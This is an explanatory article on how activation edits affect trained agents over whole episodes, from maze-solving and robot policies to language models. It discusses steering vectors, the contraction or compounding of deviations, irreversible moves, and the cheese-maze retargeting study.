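# How trained agents return to their original behaviour after their activations are edited

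## What an activation edit does to an agent that acts step by step

Neural networks now control agents such as game characters, simulated walkers and robot arms. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The trained network that turns observations into actions is the agent's *policy*. Training sets the network's weights, either by rewarding actions that lead to a goal (reinforcement learning) or by having the network copy an expert's demonstrations (imitation learning). To choose an action, the network computes thousands of intermediate values, called *activations*, which it recomputes at every step. An *activation edit* changes some of these values while the network runs, without changing the weights.

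Researchers make such edits partly to find out what a piece of the network does, since a value matters if changing it changes the behaviour. An edit can also redirect a trained agent without retraining it. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* that retraining risks damaging skills the agent already has. Over a longer run, though, edited agents often drift back to the goal or route they learned in training, some once the edit stops and others while it is still being applied. An edit can therefore have a large effect on the next action but a small effect on the outcome.

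### An agent at a fork

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves through a maze containing a piece of cheese. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and comes to a fork, called the *decision square*, where one corridor leads to the cheese and the other leads up towards the top-right corner. It tends to head for the corner because the cheese always lay near there during training. The researchers could partly redirect the agent by changing a single activation.

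Suppose that at a fork, the unedited policy moves up with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. An edit swaps these probabilities, and the agent moves right. The swap is the edit's *short-horizon effect*, which is the change it makes to the next action or the next few. Its *long-horizon effect* is the change it makes to where the agent ends up, or what it achieves, over a whole *rollout* (one run from start to finish).

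The two effects may not match. Suppose the edit lasts for only that step and moves the agent one square along the right-hand corridor before the unedited policy takes over. If the policy still steers the agent towards the corner from there, the agent turns round, and the edit has added two moves to its route. If the policy now steers it towards the cheese, perhaps because the cheese is closer, the one edited step has determined the outcome of the whole rollout.

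### How an edit outlasts its own step

The agent's actions change the environment, which then supplies the next observation. This cycle is called the *closed loop*. Editing an agent therefore differs from editing a network that answers a single question, because the edit affects the current action and, through it, later observations.

Some policies also have a memory. A *recurrent* policy passes a set of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, treat such an agent and its environment as a single system that two equations govern. In slightly simplified form:

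hₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ, hₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t (the walls, the cheese, the agent's position), oₜ is what the agent observes of it, and hₜ is the agent's hidden state. The policy computes the action aₜ from oₜ and hₜ. The function f updates the hidden state, and T determines how the environment responds to an action.

In these equations, an edit at step t can affect step t+1 in only two ways. It can change the action and therefore the next state sₜ₊₁, for example by putting the agent in a different position or making it push a box it would otherwise have left alone. It can also change what f writes into the memory hₜ₊₁. The network discards its other activations at the end of the step, and the edit doesn't change the weights.

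A *memoryless policy* computes each action from the current observation alone. The first equation therefore does not apply, and the edit can have a lasting effect only by changing where the agent is. The maze agent works this way. So does OpenVLA, a *vision-language-action model* (a robot policy, built on a vision-language model, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements). Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran it on one camera image and one instruction per step in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*

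If an edit to a memoryless policy at one step doesn't change the action, then, apart from chance, the next state and observation are also unchanged and the edit has no later effect. In a recurrent policy, the same edit can leave the current action unchanged but still change an action ten steps later.

*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (Lee, 2026) covers an intermediate case, robot policies that read a short history of observations. That history contains sensor readings but none of the network's internal activations, so an edit can affect later steps only by changing the robot's actions and, through them, its later sensor readings. A changed reading may stay in the history for several steps.

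In a closed loop, whether a deviation shrinks, persists or grows depends on both the policy and the environment, so the loop alone does not make a return more likely. Lee describes the danger of compounding errors in imitation-trained robots, where a small error takes the robot into conditions that the demonstrations barely cover and the policy errs again.

### One-step and sustained edits

A *one-step edit* changes the agent's activations at a single time step, while a *sustained edit* changes them at every step. The simplest sustained edit replaces one layer's activations x with x + αv. Here v is a *steering vector*, a fixed direction chosen to push behaviour one way, and α sets the strength of the edit.

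Other sustained edits change from step to step. Lee's method applies a fixed map to one layer's activations at every control step, so the edit depends on the incoming activations. (Lee calls these activations a "hidden state", but the policy does not carry them forward as memory.) Das and colleagues train a second, smaller network to choose a new edit at each step based on the robot's current situation.

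Returning after a one-step edit is relatively easy, because the original policy then runs unedited and only has to cope with a new position or a disturbed memory. A sustained edit is applied again at every step, so an agent that returns anyway may be counteracting it. Alternatively, the edit may no longer affect the agent's choices. A fixed vector that changes which way the agent turns at a fork in a maze may have no effect on what it does three corridors later.

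A language model is similar to an agent that acts step by step, because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and the text so far serves as its environment. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) edited models' activations at every token to steer them towards an irrelevant topic. They asked Llama-3.3-70B a question about calculating probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

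A second model, used as a judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, because the second still contained a stray reference to an optical law. Successful restarts appeared in 3.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's responses and in under 1% of those from the four smaller models. Models can therefore return to the topic during a sustained edit, but they rarely did here, and the return in this example was incomplete. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss responses that gradually returned to the topic without one.

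### What counts as recovery

*Recovery* can mean three things, which are often confused. An edited agent can return to its trained goal, ending up where it would have without the edit. It can return to its trained route, the path it would have taken without the edit. Or, if the agent is recurrent, its hidden state can return to its usual range of values.

An edited agent can recover its goal without recovering its original route. This can't happen in the mazes that Mini and colleagues used, because they contain no loops. An agent in the wrong corridor can reach the corner only by coming back through the fork, so if it recovers its goal, it also recovers its route. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) built a gridworld (a small world of squares) with two routes to one goal. There an edited agent can reach its goal every time and never go back to its old route.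 Anyone who counted only arrivals would conclude that the agent had fully recovered, or that the edit had no effect.

Li and colleagues added random noise once to the hidden states of trained recurrent agents. In mazes and many arcade games, the hidden states soon returned to their usual cycle, but they took much longer in two games with many moving opponents or prey. However, a settled hidden state does not prove that the agent is behaving well. When Li and colleagues fed the networks a fixed, repeating stream of observations, most of the stable cycles that formed produced the wrong actions.

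Sometimes an agent appears to have returned to its old behaviour when it never left it, because the edit did not affect the decision. In the two-route gridworld, the unedited policy took the upper route with probability 0.43. Poupart and colleagues built a steering vector from the average difference in activations between runs along the upper route and runs along the lower one. With that vector applied, the probability was 0.41, a difference well within the spread between repeats.

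At the fork, a memoryless policy receives the same observation in both kinds of run, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. Anything the vector captured therefore came from squares after the choice. If we look only at the outcome, the agent seems to have recovered from the edit. Measuring the action probabilities at the edited step shows whether there was any short-horizon effect to recover from.

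An edit can also break the agent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited an agent that solves a box-pushing puzzle. They found that too weak an edit could fail to produce the intended move, while too strong an edit could cause random actions. If an agent moving at random rejoins its old path by chance, or runs out of time far from where the edit was meant to send it, it has not returned to a trained goal.

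McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern in text. Weak edits did little, strong edits made the output incoherent, and successful restarts were most common in a narrow range of strengths in between. Researchers who claim that an agent recovered therefore need evidence that it stayed competent after the edit, such as still taking short paths or solving puzzles.

### Three candidate explanations

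If the edit changed the decision and the agent stayed competent but still returned to its original behaviour, one explanation is that robust training taught the policy to act well from unusual states, including the state an edited agent is in. "Unusual" needs a more precise meaning here. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes between on-policy states, which the agent's own policy leads to, off-policy states, which other choices of action would lead to, and unreachable states.

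An edited maze agent reaches its new position by ordinary moves, so the position is at worst off-policy. But an edit to a hidden state can set it to values that no sequence of observations would produce.

If robust training causes the return, an unedited agent that starts from the same position should return just as well, and agents with more varied training should return more often. An agent that performs well from its usual start can still fail from other states. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started simulated walking robots from the middle of other well-trained agents' successful runs. Humanoid agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests and 81.6% of the time when started this way.

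For agents trained with another algorithm, resetting them to their own earlier states during training cut failures by more than two-thirds in most settings. But a four-legged robot, which is hard to topple, failed only about 4% of the time from states that other agents had reached, even without special training, so a low failure rate can reflect a forgiving environment rather than a robust policy.

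There is similar evidence from robot arms. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of OpenVLA. The version trained by trial and error recovered from failed grasps and from objects that moved mid-task, while the version trained on demonstrations carried on despite position errors, probably because the demonstrations never contained such cases. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) obtained more robust behaviour from demonstrations alone. They disturbed the robot's recorded position during training and left the first part of its planned movement free to correct the error. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started robot policies from states in which a task had already gone off course, and found that performance from the normal start did not determine performance from these states.

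The second candidate explanation is *redundancy*. A network may hold several representations of the same goal, so that editing one leaves the others unchanged. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of activations) that track the cheese, but moving the cheese redirected the agent more strongly than editing all eleven did, which suggests there were further copies they had not found. If redundancy is the cause, the unedited copies should weaken the edit's effect from the first step, before any new observation arrives, and editing more copies together should make the agent less likely to return to its original behaviour.

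Work on language models complicates the picture. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knock out one attention layer, another increases its effect, as though a backup had switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch is involved. They varied the signal in a key component by degrees, with λ = 1 for the intact signal, 0 for none and −1 for its reverse, and measured how much each later component contributed to the model's true-or-false verdict. For 68 of the 81 components they could test, the contribution depended reliably on λ and closely followed a straight line:

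E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was negative in 52 of the components. Such a component, called a *counterweight*, already opposes the key signal in the intact model, and its opposition weakens when the signal does. This weaker opposition can be mistaken for a second copy of the goal compensating for the lost signal. These measurements come from single answers without a closed loop, and whether agents contain counterweights of this type is an open question.

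The third possible cause is environmental feedback, in which new observations overwrite the edited content. The edit may have made the network compute as if the cheese were somewhere else, but the next image still shows the cheese in its original place. If this is the cause, the return to original behaviour should weaken when researchers freeze the observations or alter them to agree with the edit. The return should also be quickest after one-step edits, because a sustained edit restores its content as fast as the observations remove it.

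A memoryless policy recomputes all its activations from the new observation at each step, so no edited activation remains after a one-step edit ends. Redundant copies of the edited information can explain why the edit changed so little at that step, but not why the agent later turned round. It must have turned round because of the new observation and how the policy learned to respond to it.

The last point also shows why the three explanations can hold together. An observation helps the agent recover only if training has taught the policy to respond usefully to it, so feedback and robust training will often appear together, and redundancy may already have limited how far the agent strayed. McKenzie and colleagues partly separated the explanations in their language model. When they gave the unedited model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, so the text alone can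 trigger a correction. But recent on-topic text accounted for only about half of the quality of what followed, so the rest must have another source.

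## How an edit's effect shrinks, persists or grows over an episode

Simple arithmetic links an edit's short-horizon effect to its long-horizon effect. Let d be the agent's *deviation*, its distance from where it would have been without the edit. The unit could be squares in a maze or centimetres of a robot hand's position. From one step to the next,

d(t+1) = r·d(t) + u(t)

Here u(t) is the push from the edit at step t, and r describes how the closed loop changes an existing deviation. The deviation shrinks (*contracts*) when r is below 1, persists when r is 1, and grows (*compounds*) when r is above 1.

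Suppose a one-step edit displaces the agent by 1, and each later step multiplies the deviation by r. Ten steps later, the deviation is r¹⁰. If a sustained edit instead pushes by 1 at each of ten steps, the deviation just after the last push is 1 + r + r² + … + r⁹, because the first push has been multiplied by r nine times, the second eight times, and the last not at all.

| r | One push of 1, ten steps later | A push of 1 at each of ten steps | Ten one-step effects added up |
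|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 15.9 | 10 |

A researcher who measures a one-step effect of 1 and adds up ten of them predicts a deviation of 10, regardless of r. That is more than twice the actual deviation when r is 0.8 and well below it when r is 1.1. The error grows with longer edits. With r = 0.8 the deviation can never exceed 1/(1 − r) = 5, so a hundred steps of editing produce barely more deviation than ten steps.

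If the sustained edit stops after ten steps and r is 0.8, the deviation falls from 4.5 to about 0.5 over the next ten. If the edit continues, the deviation settles near 5. Contraction can therefore explain a return after the edit stops, but if the deviation reaches zero while the edit continues, the push u must also have faded. Some methods deliberately vary u in response to the remaining error, as proportional-integral-derivative control does. Of the three candidate explanations, redundancy acts mainly on u, while feedback and robust training act mainly on r.

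### What determines r

Control theory has a more general version of the formula. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, compare two runs of one system that start in different states, x₁ and x′₁, and receive different inputs, uₖ and u′ₖ. The system is *exponentially incrementally stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two runs,

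‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

The first term is the starting difference, which fades with time. The second adds up the pushes, giving older ones less weight. With C = 1 and ρ = r, the right-hand side equals the deviation formula's result after t steps. A larger C allows a deviation to grow for a while before it shrinks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) likens this property to "recoverability", an imitation-learning term for how easily an agent can make up for a wrong action.

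The value of r depends on both the network and the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that two policies can each be stable in their own environment but unstable in the other's, even when both environments are stable without a policy. A sustained edit in effect changes the policy, so it may change r as well as supplying u.

Some trained agents shrink a small deviation, while others amplify it. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with three algorithms on seven simulated control tasks, then nudged the starting state by 0.0001 and tracked the gap between the original and nudged runs. They report the gap's average logarithmic growth rate, the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, which corresponds to r = e^λ. With no controller, the exponent was zero, so the gap neither grew nor shrank. Agents trained with two of the algorithms shrank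 the gap on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the walking and running tasks, agents trained with any of the three made it grow. Changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made its runs visibly diverge after 50 steps.

A growing deviation does not always harm performance. The third algorithm, Dreamer V3, amplified nudges even on the simple tasks, yet its rewards converged again because the agent kept circling within a region of high reward, though it never returned to its original route. Training can also change the growth rate. *GIFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning trained policies with a penalty on divergence cut the exponent by a factor of ten while preserving task performance.

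In robots trained on demonstrations, deviations seem to shrink only rarely. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, disturbed a single action of simulated robot arms by about as much as their policies typically err. When the policy then responded to each new observation, only 3 to 88 starting states per task showed clear contraction (a rate that would at least halve the deviation over 24 steps), while hundreds did not. Responding to observations often stopped deviations from clearly growing, but seldom made them shrink instead. Like Liu and colleagues, Goyal attributes this to the lack of recoveries in the demonstrations. An activation edit that changed one action by the same amount would presumably leave a similar deviation, so the robot might not return to its original path.

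### A fork and a one-way door

The deviation formula suits movements that vary continuously. At a fork, where an agent takes one branch or the other, the probability of taking each branch is a better measure.

Suppose the unedited policy enters a new branch 10% of the time and a one-step edit raises this to 80%. The edit's short-horizon effect is 70 percentage points. At the next square the unedited policy is back in control, and it turns round nine times in ten. If an agent that doesn't turn round there stays in the branch for good, the edited agent stays with probability 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, and the unedited one with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The 70-point effect on the action has become a 7-point effect on the outcome. (Agents that turn round get another choice at the fork, but counting those extra chances raises the figure only to 7.7.)

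Suppose the entrance to the branch now has a one-way door, while the edit and the measurement at the fork stay the same. The agent can no longer turn back, so 80% of edited agents stay in the branch, compared with 10% of unedited ones, and the edit's effect on the outcome is the full 70 percentage points.

In both cases, the long-horizon effect equals the change in the action's probability times the difference the action makes once the unedited policy resumes. That difference is 0.1 without the door and 1 with it.

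A sustained edit needs a longer sum, and a proof by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supplies it. They compared an imitator with an expert, but the algebra holds for any two policies. Let J be the expected cost of a rollout, such as the number of steps spent off the original route. Then

J(edited) − J(unedited) = Σₜ E[Q(sₜ, edited action) − Q(sₜ, unedited action)]

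Q is the expected cost from state sₜ to the end of the rollout if the agent takes the given action and then follows the unedited policy. E averages over the states that the edited agent reaches at step t. One-step effects therefore add up exactly if each one includes its consequences to the end of the rollout and is measured in states that the edited agent reaches. Changes in action probabilities measured in unedited runs meet neither condition.

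The sum also limits the total effect of many small changes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses μ for the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues show that the total loss is at most μTε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average chance per step of choosing differently from the expert. If an edit changes the action at 5% of 100 steps, and the unedited policy could undo each change with two extra moves, the edit adds at most ten moves in total. If a wrong action is irreversible, μ can be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the limit almost useless.

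### Moves that the agent cannot undo

A brief edit can have a lasting effect if it leads the agent to make an irreversible move, because even a well-trained policy cannot undo that move. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box that an edited agent pushes into a corner stays there after the edit ends.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a way to measure a move's degree of reversibility: record whether the agent returns to the earlier state within K steps, and average the results into a probability. At the fork, this probability is at least 0.9 without the door and zero with it. It depends on the policy as well as the environment, since an agent may have a way back and not take it.

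How much a wrong action matters depends on when the agent takes it. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game Pong, where moving the paddle the wrong way may do no harm while the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct it. The paper defines the *criticality* of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the agent's own for the next n steps. A one-step edit tested only at uncritical moments will look harmless, and the agent will appear to recover easily.

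A deviation can also last because one mistake leads the policy to repeat it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from human drivers that the best predictor of braking now is having braked a moment ago. Once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, even though it could undo the mistake by driving on.

Editing a language model's activations at a single token can affect the rest of its response through the text it writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives an example in which researchers edited activations only at the last token of the prompt. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse the request. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that a one-token edit shifted the model's internal state only slightly at the next step, and recommends repeating the edit throughout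 the response. Both findings can hold because the model does not delete what it has written, so "Sorry" can continue to shape the response after most of the edit's effect on the internal state has faded. The word may not be the only cause of the refusal, since later tokens can also draw on stored activations from the edited one.

### Long routes

A sustained edit meant to steer an agent along a new route has to work repeatedly, so it can fail on most rollouts even if it is likely to work at each step. If the edited agent makes the intended move with probability 0.9 at each step, and a single failure takes it off the route, it completes a 20-step route with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

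In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of completing them all falls to a given level, s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number is about ln(s)/ln(p). The chance falls to one half after about 7 steps when p is 0.9, and after about 69 when p is 0.99. So when an edit already works on most single steps, making it slightly more reliable can make the route it controls many times longer.

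The calculation assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects a failure. Either assumption can fail in an edited agent. Many steps in a maze are not real choices. If a 20-square route has two forks and the agent reliably walks along the corridors between them, the edit has to succeed only twice, and the agent completes the route 81% of the time. A sustained edit may also bring the agent back to the new route after a missed turn. (A plain product always penalises longer routes, which is why Mini and colleagues normalised their path probabilities for length.)

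The chance of success at each step can also change over an episode. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but their accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers, except in models that reasoned before answering. An edited agent's compliance at the first fork is therefore weak evidence that it will comply at the tenth.

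### What the linear formula leaves out

The deviation formula assumes that doubling a push doubles its effect, and it uses the same r everywhere. But real agents have thresholds. If a policy always takes its highest-scoring action, an edit that narrows the gap between two actions' scores without reversing their order produces no push, but a slightly stronger edit that reverses the order changes the action.

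Growth is also limited. With r = 1.1, a deviation of 1 would exceed 13,000 after a hundred steps, which is impossible in a small maze. In Young and Pugeault's walking tasks, the runs separated quickly but stayed within a bounded set of states. Goyal found that the gap between disturbed and undisturbed runs usually opened in the first few steps and then levelled off. When a robot arm lifting an object replayed recorded actions after the disturbance, 69.7% of starting states counted as unstable when measured over eight steps, but only 21.1% when measured over 24. A growth rate measured over a few steps can therefore overstate the long-term effect, just as a one-step effect can.

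The most important omission is that an agent may have more than one stable behaviour. Suppose it tends to settle at position 0 or position 10, with the dividing line at 5, and r is 0.8 below 5. A single push of 4 from position 0 fades away, while a push of 6 takes the agent across the line, and it then settles at 10. Duration also matters. A sustained push of 0.9 per step never gets the agent past 4.5. A push of 1.1 per step takes it across the line on the eleventh step, so the agent returns to 0 if the edit lasts ten steps and settles at 10 if it lasts eleven. The unedited policy then keeps it at 10, even though nothing in the environment blocks its return.

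Evidence that an agent recovers from an edit applies only to edits of the size and kind that researchers tested. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) certifies that a trained pendulum controller makes disturbed runs converge again, but only for disturbances below a calculated size.

The direction of an edit also affects whether an agent recovers. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) studies the weakest push that can knock a system out of a stable behaviour. For a random push just above that threshold, the chance of knocking the system out scales as ε^((N−1)/2), where ε is the margin above the threshold and N is the number of dimensions. With 101 dimensions, halving the margin makes this about 10¹⁵ times less likely, but a push aimed in the right direction still succeeds. Networks have hundreds or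 thousands of activations, so an agent that withstands random noise, as many of Li and colleagues' recurrent agents did, may still fail to recover from a steering vector of the same size.

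## A maze agent redirected by changing one activation

Mini and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to find where a trained policy network represents a goal. They used a network trained in an earlier project on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their smallest edit changed one of 32,768 activations and often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

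### A network with two goals

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image one small patch at a time. At every step it receives a 64 × 64-pixel image of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The agent trained for 200 million steps across 100,000 mazes. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode.

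During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so heading for the corner earned almost the same reward as heading for the cheese, and the agent learned to do both. Mini and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze and collected about 5,200 runs in which the agent had to choose between the corner and the cheese at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

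Three distances correctly predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese near the fork or near the top-right corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them, although it doesn't change how far the agent has to walk.

The agent tends to move towards the corner even when there is no cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that the agent still moved up, towards the corner, with a probability above 0.8. In another maze, where progress required a step to the left, the agent took that step with probability 0.96, so it was not just moving up out of habit. Each result comes from a single maze, but both fit the larger sample. They also make edits harder to test, because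 an agent that ignores an edited cheese signal may be behaving just as it does when it ignores real cheese.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the high values in 11 of the channels moved with it.

A channel can track the cheese's position without influencing what the agent does, so the researchers tested the 11 channels by *resampling*. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the channels' activations, and pasted them in while the network processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, while those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other place.

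Across 200 mazes, pasting in activations for a different cheese position changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for the same position. The channels therefore affect the decision largely through the cheese's position, though they seem to carry something else too, since pasting in the same position still changed some actions. The 40% is not a success rate, because the new position is sometimes down the same branch as the old one, where the action should not change, and because the agent ignores even real cheese in many mazes.

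The same kind of edit looks far weaker when its effect is averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Resampling from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by only 1.26%, against 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels, picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues found these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the original 11 channels carried only the cheese's position.

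The average may also hide large changes at a few squares. The agent has little to decide in a corridor, so averaging over all squares dilutes the edit's effect at the forks. The same edit can look much stronger when researchers measure only at forks than when they measure at every square.

### Changing a single activation

*Retargeting* means sending the agent to a square the researchers choose. Mini and colleagues took channel 55, one of the 11, and set the activation corresponding to the chosen square to +5.5, where real cheese normally produces about 0.6. They picked this strength by trying a range of values on one maze. They did not edit any other activation or the picture of the maze, so nothing in the picture marked the target. They reapplied the edit at every step.

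The agent often went to the targeted part of the maze instead of the real cheese, but not always. In other mazes, the same edits sometimes left the most probable path unchanged, especially when the target was far from the agent's usual route, and the agent went to its old corner. Resampling activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner also mostly failed to redirect the agent, which still headed for the top right.

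A reader of an early write-up by Mini and colleagues asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might just record where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing the recorded position is part of retargeting the motivation. The reader's interpretation suggests that a false cheese position can redirect the agent only if real cheese in that position would have done so.

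### What a per-step probability of 0.647 means

To measure retargeting across whole mazes, the researchers removed the cheese and chose a target square. They then multiplied together the probabilities of the actions along the shortest path from the start to the target, with the edit in place at every step. Since such a product shrinks as the path gets longer, they took its nth root, where n is the number of steps:

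normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This measure is the geometric mean of the per-step probabilities along the path. If every step has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9 whether the path has five steps or fifty. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

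Mini and colleagues describe the measure as a rough guide to how likely the agent is to visit a square, but it is easy to mistake for the chance of getting there. If a target is 20 steps away and its path has a normalized probability of 0.647, the chance that the agent walks straight there is 0.647²⁰, or 0.017%, which is about one run in 6,000. Editing all 11 channels would raise the normalized probability to 0.695, making the direct walk about four times as likely, but its chance would still be only 0.069%, or about one run in 1,400.

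The formula counts only direct walks, so it leaves out those in which the agent pauses or steps back but still arrives. Two agents could each have a normalized probability of 0.65 on a 20-step path and still differ greatly in how often they arrive. One moves forward with probability 0.65 at every step, stays put with probability 0.3 and steps back with probability 0.05. It almost always arrives, after about 33 steps. The other follows corridors with probability 0.99 but takes the correct branch at each of two forks only 1.5% of the time. If a wrong turn leads it to the corner and it stays there, it almost never arrives.

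Averaging over squares also hides differences between targets. An average of 0.65 could come from half the targets scoring 0.95 and half scoring 0.35. If every target were 20 steps away, the agent would walk straight to the high-scoring ones 36% of the time and almost never to the others. Overall, it would walk straight to the target 18% of the time, about a thousand times the 0.018% calculated from the average (0.65²⁰). The averages of 0.647 and 0.695 therefore do not describe any particular path. They also include squares that the agent would probably have visited without any edit, so they do not measure the edit's contribution.

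### Where control is weakest

Mini and colleagues compared the edited figure with the unedited one in 100 mazes, using the seven cheese-tracking channels they considered effective. They sorted the target squares by distance from the *top-right path*, the route from the start to the top-right corner. The further a target was from this path, the lower its normalized path probability.

The unedited agent's figure also fell with distance from the path, and the ratio of edited to unedited stayed above 1 throughout, so the edit helped at every distance but started from a lower base farther away. For example, if the edit raised the per-step probability from 0.5 to 0.6 on a 20-step path, the direct walk would become about 38 times as likely but would still happen less than once in 25,000 runs.

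The researchers also report that retargeting becomes less effective as mazes get larger. Larger mazes contain squares further from the top-right path, which would lower the average even if maze size made no difference at a given distance. Turner, one of the study's authors, had earlier looked at individual mazes and noticed the opposite: the agent tended to be less retargetable in small mazes. He had no explanation for this. The two observations may be compatible, since the reported result is an average over all target squares and Turner's was an impression from particular examples.

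### Removing one goal and strengthening the other

The study also used two steering vectors, each covering all 128 channels. The *cheese vector* is the difference that the cheese makes to the activations when the agent stands at the start:

cheese vector = activations with the cheese − activations without the cheese

The researchers computed the vector once for each maze, with the agent at the starting square, and subtracted it from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this leaves exactly the activations the agent would have in the same maze without cheese. At any other square, the match is no longer exact because the vector was computed for a different position, so the edit is not guaranteed to work.

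Across 100 mazes, the edit reduced the median probability of the move towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's moves somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network. Turner found that the method also worked on the other networks from the same project, except one that never went out of its way for cheese. The evidence was weaker for a network that rarely did.

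Subtracting the cheese vector often made the agent behave as if the researchers had hidden the cheese, although in a few mazes it did not. Adding the vector, however, did nothing. A likely reason is that the vector represents the cheese at one location rather than a general drive to find it. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the network already represents the cheese at that location, strengthening the signal may have no effect.

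The *top-right vector* came from two versions of a maze. One had an open path to the extreme top-right corner, and in the other, the original, walls blocked that path:

top-right vector = activations with the path open − activations in the original maze

Adding the top-right vector drew the agent to the top-right corner, even in mazes where it would normally have stopped short. In one maze, Turner found a small effect at half strength and a large one at full strength. Five times the strength had little further effect, and at twenty times the agent favoured moves down and left, away from the corner. A vector from one maze often worked in others, but one from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

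Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner could not say why. The vector may capture only the extra attraction of the open path. The agent already tends towards the top right in the original maze, so whatever produces that tendency appears in both sets of activations and cancels out. Whatever the explanation, researchers cannot assume that subtracting a vector will have the opposite effect to adding it.

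The study scored both vectors by the action probabilities at the fork, which is a short-term effect. For the cheese vector, this score is probably a good guide to the outcome while the edit lasts, because the mazes have no loops and an agent that keeps turning away from the cheese at the fork cannot reach it by another route.

### Does the network hold spare copies of the goal?

Moving the real cheese to a target square redirected the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the researchers inferred that the network holds other copies of the cheese's position. If the cheese affected behaviour only through the 11 channels, editing them should work about as well as moving the cheese.

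The edit may also imitate cheese poorly. Real cheese changes the input image, so every layer computes its usual response. The edit to channel 55 creates a single spike about nine times the usual height, on a grid coarser than the largest mazes, and leaves the surrounding activations unchanged. It could therefore have a weaker effect than real cheese even if the network held no other copies of the cheese's location.

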